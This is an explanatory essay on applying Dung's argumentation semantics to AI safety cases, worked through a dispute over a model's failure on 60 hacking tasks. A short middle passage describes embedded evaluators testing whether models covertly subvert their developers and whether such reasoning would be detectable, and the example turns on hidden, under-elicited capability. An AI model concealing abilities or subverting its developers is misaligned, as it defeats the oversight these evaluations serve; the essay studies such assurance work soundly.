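# Formal argumentation semantics for AI safety cases: representing support, attack and defeat

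## What an AI safety case is and how people dispute one

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An assurance case does the same for any critical property, such as security. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and industries from carmaking to healthcare have since adopted them. Typically, the company that wants to run the system writes the argument, and a regulator or independent assessor looks for flaws in it.

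*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) applies the idea to artificial intelligence. It proposes that developers of the most capable general-purpose models write safety cases to inform their own high-stakes decisions, such as whether to deploy, and to let regulators check compliance.

People raise objections to safety cases, and others reply to those objections. Formal argumentation, a field that began with a 1995 paper by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, represents arguments and objections as a graph and computes which of them can be accepted. Leading assurance researchers hold that Dung's theory has no direct use in safety cases, although it looks well suited to them. Judging whether these researchers are right requires knowing what a safety case contains and how people dispute one in practice.

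### The same argument in words, in CAE and in GSN

Suppose a developer tests a new model on 60 hacking tasks and the model fails all of them. The developer concludes that the model cannot carry out a complete cyberattack, from the first break-in to the final damage, without human help. Researchers call this form of argument an inability argument. Goemans and colleagues have published a safety-case template for cyber inability, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026).

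The argument has three parts. The claim is that the model cannot carry out a complete attack alone. The evidence is the log of 60 failed attempts. The inference step that links them is that a model able to carry out a complete attack would have solved at least one of these tasks. The developer may never have stated this step.

Safety engineers usually draw this as a diagram. Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), a notation from the London consultancy Adelard, has a separate kind of node for each part. Lee and colleagues define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object, an argument as the rule that bridges the gap from what people know or assume to the claim, and evidence as an artefact that establishes facts people can trust. Read from the top, the example looks like this:

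```
CLAIM      The model cannot carry out a complete cyberattack alone.
   |
ARGUMENT   A model able to carry out a complete attack would have
           solved at least one of these 60 tasks.
   |
EVIDENCE   Log of the 60 test runs: no task solved.
```

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the other main notation, originated at the University of York. Its users maintain a shared definition, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). GSN has six core elements. A goal (drawn as a rectangle) is a claim, a strategy (a parallelogram) describes how lower goals support a higher one, and a solution (a circle) refers to evidence. The other three, context, assumptions and justifications, are drawn to the side. An arrow with a solid head means "supported by", and a hollow head means "in context of".

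```
GOAL G1          The model cannot carry out a complete cyberattack alone.
  in context of    CONTEXT C1: "alone" means with no human help after
                   the first instruction.
  supported by
STRATEGY S1      Argue from failure on tasks that sample the steps
                 of an attack.
  in context of    JUSTIFICATION J1: a model able to complete an attack
                   would solve at least one such task.
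  supported by
GOAL G2          The model failed all 60 test tasks.
  supported by
SOLUTION Sn1     Log of the 60 test runs.
```

The GSN version is longer partly because it separates the statement that the model failed from the log that supports it. The inference step also has no node of its own. Its content is split between the strategy and the justification, and the diagram is still legal without J1.

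In CAE, "argument" means the single step from evidence to claim. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group uses the word for a connected series of claims meant to establish an overall claim. Formal argumentation is closer to the SCSC usage, since an argument there is usually the premises, step and conclusion together. From here on, "argument" means all three, and "inference step" means the step from premises to conclusion.

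Safety cases sometimes leave out the argument linking evidence to a claim. Feakins and colleagues point to a CAE safety case in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument node in between. A reviewer who doubts that the evidence supports the claim then has no stated argument to dispute.

### Three kinds of defeater

Safety engineers call a recorded objection a defeater, even if it turns out to be wrong. A safety case can therefore contain dozens of defeaters and still be sound, as long as its authors have answered them.

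Two of the three kinds come from the philosopher John Pollock, who studied good reasoning that new information can overturn. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater attacks the link between the reason and the conclusion. Pollock's usual example of undercutting is an object that looks red. Learning that a red lamp is shining on it removes the original reason for thinking it is red, without giving any reason to think it is another colour. In the 2010s Charles Weinstock, John Goodenough and Ari Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, applied both kinds to assurance cases and added undermining, which is an objection to the evidence or premise itself.

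The argument from the 60 tasks is open to all three kinds of objection. A second laboratory might report that the same model took over a test network from start to finish without help, which rebuts the claim. An engineer might notice that each task had a ten-minute limit, so that even a capable attacker would have failed. This undercuts the argument, because the log doesn't support the conclusion even though the log is accurate and the conclusion may well be true. Or someone might reread the log and find that on 14 tasks the test machine never started, which undermines the evidence.

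The developer's next step should depend on the kind of objection. If a rebuttal succeeds, the developer should drop the claim and probably hold back the model. If an undercutting or undermining objection succeeds, the developer has lost one reason for thinking the model safe, but can look for another because the objection doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

### Who writes these documents and who reviews them

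In 2026, AI developers write their own safety cases. Google DeepMind has published one, and a review of it is also public. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power.

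Feakins and colleagues, who come from the assurance tradition, think the AI field has moved far from the practice it borrowed. An engineer's safety case follows a system from early design to decommissioning. AI safety cases mostly justify a release decision after the model exists, by arguing that testers could not find the dangerous behaviour. The argument from 60 failed tasks is an example.

A safety case has its conclusion fixed in advance, namely that the system is safe enough, whereas a risk report, such as the Risk Reports Anthropic publishes, estimates how large the risk is and may conclude that it is too large. Ryan Greenblatt, of the research group Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that transparency should focus on risk reports rather than safety cases. Feakins and colleagues summarise the complaint as being that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should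 concentrate on collecting evidence instead. The worry is plausible, since people whose job is to argue for safety may get worse at noticing danger. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case largely consists of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that the criticism really applies to "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made. This reply defends the engineering tradition better than it defends the AI documents Greenblatt had in mind, and Feakins and colleagues say that his criticism echoes their own.

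In practice the two kinds of document differ little. One section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report makes what is effectively a safety claim: that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any domain is very low. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the section in May and disputed it. Part of Anthropic's evidence was an internal survey of how people used the model. METR raised undercutting objections to the size of the sample, the coarseness of the questions and the framing, and concluded that the results were little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer, which undermines the evidence itself. Finally, it noticed a gap in the overall argument: AI could substantially speed up AI research before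 fully automating it, which could also add to the danger.

METR nonetheless agreed with the conclusion. Its own evaluations since the model's release had indicated that the model could not do the work in key domains, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence. Recording only METR's verdict would leave out the main finding of its review, while recording only its objections would wrongly suggest that it rejected the claim. Any record of a dispute, formal or informal, therefore has to keep a claim separate from the reasons offered for it.

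METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk reports in October 2025 and March 2026, and two sections of the August 2026 Risk Report that autumn. The terms of its reviews varied a good deal. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication but redacted nothing. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), the reviewers saw extensive non-public data. They agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the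 reviewers found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Both companies gave outsiders more access that autumn. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. It cannot veto their reports, as Boero noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

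OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo has six people inside the company for four months, as it explained in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, which Apollo calls subversion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims they are to test:

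- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

These could serve as the upper goals of a GSN diagram with little change. That fits the approach Apollo had set out in September in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposed assessments that verify or falsify developers' safety claims.

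In a six-week pilot, Transluce staff may read OpenAI's safety case documentation. Transluce stated in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that this access is not comparable to an employee's, and that it may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Mowshowitz also quotes Apollo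 as saying it is free to disclose any refusal.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders should spend their time checking claims. Cotra thinks companies' public claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove, and that the field lacks published evidence. In Cotra's view, investigators should form hypotheses and test them, as scientists do, and show enough of the results for readers to judge for themselves.

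If Cotra is right that the claims are vague, that is as much a problem for formal argumentation as for Apollo, because nobody can say what would count as an attack on a vague claim. The redactions and the attestation rule are also a problem, because any computation over a public graph covers only the objections that reviewers were free to write down.

### Four arguments about one model

A dispute about the 60 test tasks can be set out in four arguments. The developer argues (A) that the model cannot carry out a complete cyberattack alone, because it failed all 60 tasks. A reviewer replies (B) that the testers did not draw out the model's full ability, and that better prompts or tools might have changed the result. The developer answers (C) that a version fine-tuned, or given extra training, to do its best also failed. The reviewer responds (D) that the fine-tuning was too weak to show anything.

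| Argument | Content | Target | Kind of objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The model failed all 60 tasks, so it cannot carry out a complete cyberattack alone | none | none |
| B | The testers did not draw out the model's full ability | A | Undercutting: the failures are real but show little |
| C | A version fine-tuned to do its best also failed | B | Rebutting: a reason to think the tests missed no hidden ability |
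| D | The fine-tuning was too weak to show anything | C | Undercutting: the second failure is real but shows little |

C is the hardest to classify because it rebuts B and also gives new evidence for the developer's original claim. Another author might draw it as support for that claim instead of as an attack on B.

If nobody answers D, most people would conclude without any theory that D defeats C, so nothing answers B, and A no longer gives a reason to believe that the model is incapable of an attack. A formal rule for deciding which arguments stand could plausibly add something to a diagram and a discussion when there are four hundred arguments and a new test result arrives halfway through the review, or when two reviewers accept all the same objections but disagree about what follows from them. The rule cannot settle whether the fine-tuning was too weak, because that depends on how much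 training the developer did and how well.

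## How Dung's frameworks decide which arguments stand

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, set out to make precise the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best." In the dispute over the 60 hacking tasks, the reviewer had the last word with D, so A does not stand. A rule that works for every dispute is harder to write, because whether A stands depends on B, which depends on C, and in a large dispute the chain may lead back to A.

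Dung's definitions address two problems with the obvious rule that an argument stands exactly when no argument that stands attacks it. *Computational Argumentation* (Prakken, 2025) explains both. If two arguments attack each other, the rule allows two opposite answers, since either can stand while the other falls. If an argument's only attacker is itself, the rule allows no answer, because the argument would have to fall if it stood and stand if it fell.

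### From attacks to extensions

An abstract argumentation framework is a pair: a set of arguments, and a set of ordered pairs recording which argument attacks which. The hacking dispute becomes:

```
arguments = {A, B, C, D}
attacks   = {(B, A), (C, B), (D, C)}

D --> C --> B --> A
```

A Dung framework contains only arguments and the attacks between them. The graph does not record that C is about fine-tuning, or that B undercuts while C rebuts. Someone has to decide which arguments attack which before the theory can be applied, and turn the accepted arguments back into conclusions afterwards. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, warn that it would be an oversimplification to treat the step in between, deciding which arguments to accept, as self-sufficient.

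Dung builds everything from a few definitions. Let S be any set of arguments in the framework.

- S is **conflict-free** if no member of S attacks a member of S.
- S **defends** an argument X if, for every argument that attacks X, some member of S attacks that attacker. (Dung's own phrase is that X is "acceptable with respect to" S.)
- S is **admissible** if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
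- The **characteristic function** F takes a set and returns everything the set defends: F(S) = {X : S defends X}.

In the hacking dispute, {B, D} is admissible because C is the only argument that attacks B, and D attacks C. The set {A, C} is conflict-free but not admissible, since neither member attacks D. The empty set is always admissible.

Each kind of extension then adds a condition.

| Extension | Definition | What it amounts to |
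|---|---|---|
| Complete | A conflict-free S with F(S) = S | S contains everything it defends and nothing it doesn't |
| Grounded | The smallest complete extension | Accept only what nobody can avoid accepting |
| Preferred | An admissible S that no larger admissible set contains | Accept as much as one consistent position can defend |
| Stable | A conflict-free S that attacks every argument outside S | Take a side on everything |

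The grounded extension is unique because a set defends every argument that its subsets defend, so enlarging F's input never removes anything from its output. Applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set, therefore never removes an argument, and in a finite framework the process stops at the grounded extension, which every complete extension contains.

Preferred extensions always exist, though there may be several. This follows from what Dung calls the Fundamental Lemma: if an admissible set S defends X, then S with X added is still admissible. Suppose adding X caused a conflict. Then either a member of S attacks X, or X attacks itself or a member of S. In the latter cases S must contain a defender that attacks X, so some member of S attacks X in every case. But S defends X, so some member of S must attack that member, which is impossible because S is conflict-free. Any admissible set,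 including the empty one, can therefore be extended to a preferred extension.

Attacks run only between pairs of arguments, so a framework can accept three arguments that conflict only when taken together. Suppose one argument concludes that a model produces 1,000 transcripts a day, another that staff can read 100 a day, and another that staff read every transcript. Any two of these conclusions could be true together, so nobody draws an attack, and all the semantics in the table accept all three arguments. *Introducing the Special Issue on 20 Years of Argument-Based Inference* (Caminada and Giacomin, 2014) reports this as a standing criticism of judging arguments by the shape of the graph alone. It also reports that several systems that build the graph from the arguments' contents avoid the problem, as long as the semantics selects complete extensions.

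### Labels instead of sets

An extension lists the winners and lumps everything else together. A reviewer usually wants to know more, since an objection that somebody has answered is very different from one that is still open. A labelling therefore gives every argument one of three labels. In a complete labelling:

- an argument is "in" exactly when every argument that attacks it is out;
- an argument is "out" exactly when at least one argument that attacks it is in;
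- every other argument is "undecided".

Baroni and colleagues set out a one-to-one correspondence between complete labellings and complete extensions. In an extension's labelling, the extension's members are "in", every argument they attack is "out", and the rest are "undecided". Conversely, the arguments labelled "in" make up the extension.

An argument that is out can still have a true conclusion. In the hacking dispute, A is out, but the model may still be unable to carry out a cyberattack.

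### Computing the grounded extension

The grounded labelling takes nothing more than patience:

1. Label in every argument that has no attackers, or whose attackers are all out.
2. Label out every argument that an in argument attacks.
3. Repeat both steps until a round changes nothing.
4. Label whatever is left undecided.

Before the reviewer answered with D, nothing attacked C, so C was in and B was out. In the next round, A's only attacker was out, so A was in. The characteristic function gives F(∅) = {C} and F({C}) = {A, C}, and applying F again adds nothing. The return of A once C rules out B is called reinstatement.

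If we now add D, which attacks C, then D is in because nothing attacks it, and C is out. B's only attacker is now out, so B is in and A is out. Adding D has reversed the labels of A, B and C, although D attacks only C directly.

Suppose the developer then contests D. The fine-tuned model's scores on practice tasks rose sharply, the developer argues, so the fine-tuning was strong enough. The reviewer still thinks it was too weak, going by the number of training steps. If neither side has the better evidence, C and D attack each other:

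```
D <--> C --> B --> A
```

Every argument now has an attacker, so step 1 never applies and all four arguments remain undecided. The set {A, C} is admissible because C defends itself against D and defends A against B, and {B, D} is admissible in the same way. No larger admissible set contains either of them, so both are preferred extensions. Both are also stable, since each attacks every argument outside it.

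| Version of the dispute | Grounded labelling | Preferred extensions | A in every preferred extension? | A in at least one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No D | A and C in, B out | {A, C} | Yes | Yes |
| D attacks C | B and D in, A and C out | {B, D} | No | No |
| C and D attack each other | All four undecided | {A, C} and {B, D} | No | Yes |

A mutual attack often means that nobody has yet judged which argument is stronger. In *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, Modgil and Prakken (2018) distinguish attacks from successful attacks, which they call defeats. When two conclusions clash, an attack succeeds only if its target isn't the stronger argument. If assessors decided that practice scores are better evidence than training steps, only C's attack would succeed, and A would be in. On their account, an undercutting attack succeeds whatever the relative strengths, because it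 already gives a reason not to draw the inference.

### Who has to win: sceptical and credulous acceptance

When a framework has several extensions, the analyst still needs a single verdict on each argument. An argument is sceptically accepted if it is in every extension and credulously accepted if it is in at least one.

The sceptical and credulous standards place different burdens of proof on a developer. Under the sceptical standard, the safety claim must be accepted however the open disputes are resolved, so every unsettled dispute counts against the developer. Under the credulous standard, the developer needs only one consistent position from which it can answer every objection, and the reviewer must rule out every such position. When C and D attack each other, A meets the credulous standard but not the sceptical one.

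B passes the credulous test too, even though B attacks A. A regulator who applied that test to every argument could find grounds in the same graph for both approving and refusing the model. Prakken thinks the right standard depends on the setting, so a judge deciding whether a suspect is guilty must reason sceptically, while a software agent with two conflicting goals may sensibly pick one and pursue it. Deciding whether to approve a potentially dangerous system looks much more like the judge's problem. But a regulator could reasonably treat objections more leniently than claims, by investigating any objection that appears in even one preferred extension. Dung's theory does not include this distinction, so the regulator would have to add it to its own rules.

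### Grounded semantics as the default for safety

Grounded semantics is a good candidate for deciding whether a developer has established a safety claim. It gives each graph exactly one labelling, so two reviewers who agree on the graph will get the same labels. They can also check the result by hand.

A less obvious advantage of the grounded extension is that an argument can't get into it solely by defending itself. Baroni and colleagues describe a numbering that shows this. An unattacked argument gets 1. An out argument gets one more than the lowest-numbered in argument that attacks it, and an in argument gets one more than the highest-numbered argument that attacks it. When an unattacked D attacks C, the numbers are D 1, C 2, B 3 and A 4, so a reviewer can trace A's status back to D. In the preferred extension {A, C}, C has no finite number because its only defence against D is its own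 attack on D. The grounded extension is the largest admissible set in which every member has a finite number, so a developer can't get a claim into it by repeating a contested reply.

The usual complaint about grounded semantics is that it misses conclusions that follow however a dispute turns out. Suppose a reviewer objects to a safety claim by citing an old log in which the model appears to have solved one of the hacking tasks. One engineer answers that the log comes from a different, larger model. Another answers that it comes from this model, but that the solution had leaked into the prompt. The two explanations are contradictory, so they attack each other, and both attack the reviewer's objection. Each preferred extension contains one explanation, which defeats the objection, and so also contains the safety claim. The grounded labelling leaves all four arguments undecided.

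Prakken calls these floating arguments and treats them as a problem for approaches that allow only one labelling. John Horty, a philosopher, argued that a sceptical reasoner may coherently reject conclusions reached this way. In his example, Bob's brother and sister each report that exactly one of their dying parents will leave Bob enough money for an investment, but they name different parents. The investment would be safe if either report were true, yet Bob might well believe neither. In *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*, Prakken replies that people who share this intuition are adding the information that the conflict makes both reports less credible, and that they should state it as a separate argument.

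Horty's reaction seems the better starting point for a safety case. If two engineers give incompatible explanations for the same log, that suggests nobody knows where the log came from, and an assessor would want to find out before relying on either explanation. The grounded labelling leads to this caution by default, whereas under preferred semantics somebody has to remember to add the missing objection.

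A more practical worry is that an undecided label can spread from an objection to the claim it attacks, which keeps the claim from being accepted. Prakken mentions the name "zombie arguments" for such objections, and B is one when C and D attack each other. If assessors treat every objection as equally strong as the reply to it, a reviewer could stall a release indefinitely with weak objections. To prevent this, assessors would have to judge relative strength, as Modgil and Prakken require, and defend those judgements.

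Grounded semantics is cautious about taking sides, but it can still lead to unsafe decisions. In the third version of the dispute, it leaves both the claim and the objections undecided, so a company that stopped only for accepted objections would go ahead. It also accepts any argument that nobody has attacked. If B, C and D are deleted, A is accepted after one round, and every argument in a safety case that no one has reviewed would be accepted in the same way. Grounded semantics is still a sensible default, but only if undecided claims are treated as not established, and only after a serious search for objections.

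### Arguments that attack themselves, and odd cycles

A safety case could contain a self-attacking argument. For example, an argument might rely on a monitoring log to conclude that the same log is corrupt. Accepting that conclusion would be a reason to distrust the evidence for it.

If an argument L attacks itself and has no other attackers, it must be undecided. It can't be in, because then its attacker would be in, and it can't be out, because then no attacker would be in. If L also attacks an argument A, and nothing else attacks A, then A is undecided too, under both grounded and preferred semantics. Prakken argues that a proper treatment must look at L's internal structure instead of simply rejecting L, but an abstract framework leaves that structure out.

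The same thing happens in any simple cycle with an odd number of arguments. Suppose three test teams each use their own software to show that another team's software is faulty. Team 1 faults team 2, team 2 faults team 3, and team 3 faults team 1. If team 1's argument is in, team 2's is out, so team 3's is in, but team 3's attacks team 1's. Starting from any other team fails in the same way. All three arguments are undecided, and the only preferred extension is empty. With four teams in a ring, there would be two preferred extensions, one containing the arguments of teams 1 and 3 and the other those of teams 2 and 4.

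Neither L nor the three teams have a stable extension, because stable semantics does not allow arguments to be undecided. Dung argues that this need not be a defect in the framework. He gives the example of a matchmaking problem with a love triangle, where each of three people prefers the next and no stable pairing exists. If anything is wrong there, he argues, it is wrong in the world that the framework models. That seems right for the three teams as well, since a semantics that declared one of them the winner would hide a conflict that somebody ought to resolve.

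But stable semantics is a poor choice for a safety tool, because one odd cycle can leave the whole framework with no stable extension. This happens if we add L to the original hacking dispute, even without connecting it to anything. Dvořák and Dunne point out in *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity* that if sceptical acceptance means being in every extension, and there are no extensions, then every argument is accepted. A tool built on that definition would approve every safety claim in the file because of one corrupt log. Requiring that at least one extension exists is an easy fix, but somebody has to know to apply it.

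In many disputes, none of these choices matters. Dung proved that if a framework has no infinite chain of attacks, which for a finite graph means no cycles, it has exactly one complete extension, which is also grounded, preferred and stable. This result applies to the hacking dispute with and without D. Grounded and preferred semantics can differ only if the graph contains an even cycle, the shortest of which is a mutual attack, so odd cycles alone don't make them differ.

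### What it costs to compute

The semantics differ enormously in their worst-case cost. Dvořák and Dunne give the following results.

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is X in the grounded extension? | Polynomial time (P-complete) |
| Is X in at least one preferred extension? | NP-complete |
| Is X in every preferred extension? | Complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy (Π₂ᵖ) |

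Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of arguments. For an NP-complete problem, one can check a proposed answer quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly. Here the proposed answer is an admissible set containing X. Any such set is enough, because every admissible set is contained in a preferred extension.

Credulous acceptance is hard to decide because attack graphs can encode logic puzzles. Each true-or-false variable becomes two arguments that attack each other, one for "true" and one for "false". Each condition in the puzzle becomes an argument that the condition fails, and every choice that would satisfy the condition attacks that argument. All the failure arguments attack a final argument, that the puzzle has a solution. This final argument is in some preferred extension exactly when the puzzle can be solved. A fast general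 method for credulous acceptance would therefore be a fast general method for a famous class of hard problems.

Sceptical acceptance is harder still. Showing that an argument X is not sceptically accepted requires finding a preferred extension without X. Confirming that a set is preferred requires ruling out every larger admissible set that contains it, which is itself a hard problem.

Under grounded semantics, an ordinary laptop could evaluate a safety case with 400 arguments in seconds, so computational complexity is not a practical concern. There are at most 160,000 possible attacks, and each round except the last labels at least one argument, so even a program that rereads every attack in every round needs about 64 million steps.

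The difficulty of computing preferred semantics depends more on the cycles among the arguments than on the number of arguments. Trying every subset of 400 arguments is infeasible, because there are about 10¹²⁰ subsets. But if removing some k arguments would break every cycle, one can try all three labels on each of those k, let the remaining labels follow, and keep the results that form complete labellings. This takes 3ᵏ attempts, which is 59,049 for k = 10 and about 3.5 billion for k = 20. The method should be fast for a review in which people mostly answer each other in threads, with ten or so real standoffs, but it could be very slow for one in which everybody attacks everybody.

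People would probably reach their limits first. Ten independent standoffs can produce 1,024 preferred extensions, and no assessor will read them all. Drawing the graph is also laborious because 400 arguments make 159,600 ordered pairs, any of which might be an overlooked attack.

### Is reinstatement too generous?

Before D was added, the developer's second test, on a fine-tuned model, had answered B. A was therefore in again, with the same label it would have had if nobody had objected. That seems too favourable to A, because the second test makes hidden ability less likely but doesn't rule it out.

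The problem grows with the number of objections. Suppose a claim faces ten independent objections, and each reply leaves a 5% chance that the objection was right. The chance that at least one was right is about 40%, but the framework still labels every objection "out" and the claim "in".

Martin Caminada has called reinstatement an important property of any rational account of argumentation, as *Extension-ranking Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (2025) recounts. Complete semantics applies it strictly: a set that defends an argument must include it. *SCC-recursiveness in infinite argumentation (extended version)* (2025) uses a cycle of three arguments to prove that several other semantics, including stage and CF2, violate reinstatement: they accept one argument in the cycle but leave out another that it defends. Using stage or CF2 would not preserve leftover doubt about A, however, because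 both agree with grounded semantics in a graph without cycles and so would also restore A completely.

Horty raised another objection to reinstatement, arguing that it can restore an argument for the wrong reason. Suppose that Microsoft employees tend to be millionaires, that new employees tend to have less than half a million, and that new employees in department X tend to have at least half a million. If more specific generalisations defeat less specific ones, the second defeats the first, but the third defeats the second and so reinstates the first. The framework then concludes that a new employee in department X is a millionaire, which nothing in the example justifies.

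Prakken agrees that the conclusion is wrong but attributes the error to how the example is formalised. Being new is a reason not to apply the generalisation about all employees, whatever one thinks about department X. If this reason is written as a separate undercutting argument, nothing defeats it, and the generalisation stays blocked. In other cases reinstatement gives the right result. Suppose John testifies that the suspect stabbed the victim. Bob, who is more credible, testifies that the suspect didn't kill the victim, and Al, who is more credible still, testifies that the suspect did. It seems reasonable to believe John again, since the only witness against him has been discredited.

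The hacking dispute resembles the Microsoft case more than the witness case. The reviewer's complaint about the first 60 tests may be correct, and a later test on a fine-tuned model doesn't improve the prompts used in the earlier ones. The later test gives a new reason to believe the same claim. A more careful graph would leave A out, because of the poor prompts, and add a separate argument from the fine-tuned model's failure, which D would then attack. The labels would then show which test the claim depends on. So carelessly drawn graphs account for part of the objection to reinstatement.

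That doesn't remove all doubt, because the new argument will also face objections that are only partly answered. One reply is that an argument can be "in" without being certain. On Prakken's view, principles of defeasible reasoning tell people what they are justified in accepting, and someone can be justified in accepting a claim they slightly doubt. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it is less reassuring when the small doubts are about a catastrophe.

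Another reply is to add the doubt to the graph as an objection, for instance if the fine-tuned test covered only some of the skills an attacker needs. But almost every reply leaves some doubt, so a scrupulous reviewer could permanently keep every safety claim from being accepted. Somebody eventually has to argue that the remaining doubt is tolerable, and Dung's definitions don't specify when such an argument succeeds.

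The more radical alternative replaces the three labels with numbers. In gradual semantics, which Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex introduced, an attack lowers an argument's strength instead of defeating it outright. Suppose an argument's strength is 1 divided by one plus the total strength of its attackers. Then A has strength 1 if nothing attacks it, 0.5 if B attacks it and nothing attacks B, and about 0.67 if C attacks B. Even after C's attack, A remains weaker than if B had never attacked it, a difference that reinstatement erases.

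But when the reviewer adds D, C drops to 0.5, B rises to 0.67, and A slips from 0.67 to 0.6. D defeats the developer's only reply, yet A's score barely changes, whereas in Dung's theory A goes from in to out. Other formulas would give different results, and it isn't clear how to choose between them for a safety decision. The starting strengths are also a problem, because there is no standard way to derive them from the structure of the arguments, as *Intrinsic Argument Strength in Structured Argumentation* (2021) notes. According to *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025), researchers have only recently begun to study gradual semantics for arguments with internal structure. For now, an assessor who wants to track remaining doubt would probably do better to keep the three labels and list the objections that had to be answered for each accepted claim.

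## Adding support and the inner structure of arguments

Almost every arrow in a safety case means that one thing supports another, but Dung's frameworks contain only attacks. They could represent the hacking dispute because each letter stood for a claim together with its evidence and the inference step. In a case with hundreds of claims, a reviewer mainly wants to know what else fails when one claim fails, and a graph of attacks between arguments can't show that if it leaves out their inner structure.

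One response is to remove the attacks instead, as Kawasaki, Moriguchi and Takahashi do in *A Proposal of a Structuring Notation for a Judgement*. They adapt GSN to court judgments and note that all of GSN's links are supporting ones. In their murder example, they replace the objection that the defendant acted in legitimate defence with a subgoal stating that there was no legitimate defence, which has its own evidence. This suits a judgment, because the court has already dealt with the objections, but a reviewer in the middle of a dispute still needs to see them.

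### What "supports" can mean

A bipolar framework adds a second set of arrows to Dung's graph, recording which argument supports which. Support can be interpreted in more than one way, as Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex (2013) point out in *Bipolarity in argumentation graphs*, and the interpretation chosen affects which claims are accepted.

Necessary support, developed in *Argumentation frameworks with necessities and their relationship with logic programs*, means that anyone who accepts the supported argument must also accept its supporter. Deductive support, usually traced to *Support in abstract argumentation* by Boella, Gabbay and colleagues, means that anyone who accepts the supporter must also accept the argument it supports.

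Researchers usually turn the support arrows into extra attacks and then apply one of Dung's semantics to the enlarged graph. Prakken gives these rules:

| Reading | Extra attacks |
|---|---|
| Necessary | Whatever attacks a supporter also attacks the argument it supports. An argument also attacks whatever its supporters attack. |
| Deductive | Whatever attacks an argument also attacks its supporters. An argument also attacks whatever the arguments it supports attack. |

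Suppose a developer breaks a safety claim P into two subclaims:

```
P    The model is safe to release, as far as cyberattacks go.
S1   The model cannot carry out a complete cyberattack alone.
S2   The model gives human attackers little useful help.
```

A reviewer then reports a trial in which novices broke into far more test machines with the model than without it. Call this objection X. It attacks S2 and nothing else. A different reviewer might instead raise Y, that thieves could easily copy the model and retrain it for attacks, which attacks P directly. With one objection at a time, and nothing attacking the objection, the labels are:

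| Objection | Reading | S1 | S2 | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X attacks S2 | Necessary | in | out | out |
| X attacks S2 | Deductive | in | out | in |
| Y attacks P | Necessary | in | in | out |
| Y attacks P | Deductive | out | out | out |

Necessary support fits a safety decomposition much better than deductive support does. Deductive support lets P survive the loss of S2, but the developer split P into two parts because P needs both. Its answer in the last row is just as bad, because the risk of theft is no reason to doubt that the model failed its tests. Deductive support gives these answers because it treats each subclaim as enough by itself to establish P.

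Deductive support also causes problems when an inference step has exceptions. Prakken, in *On support relations in abstract argumentation as abstractions of inferential relations*, uses a stock example: Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans typically are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. It is reasonable to accept that Nixon was a Quaker and deny that he was a pacifist. But if the argument that he was a Quaker deductively supports the argument that he was a pacifist, it also attacks the argument that he wasn't, and no extension can contain both it and the argument it attacks. In the same way, a log of 60 failed tasks would attack another laboratory's report of a successful cyberattack, even though both could be accurate.

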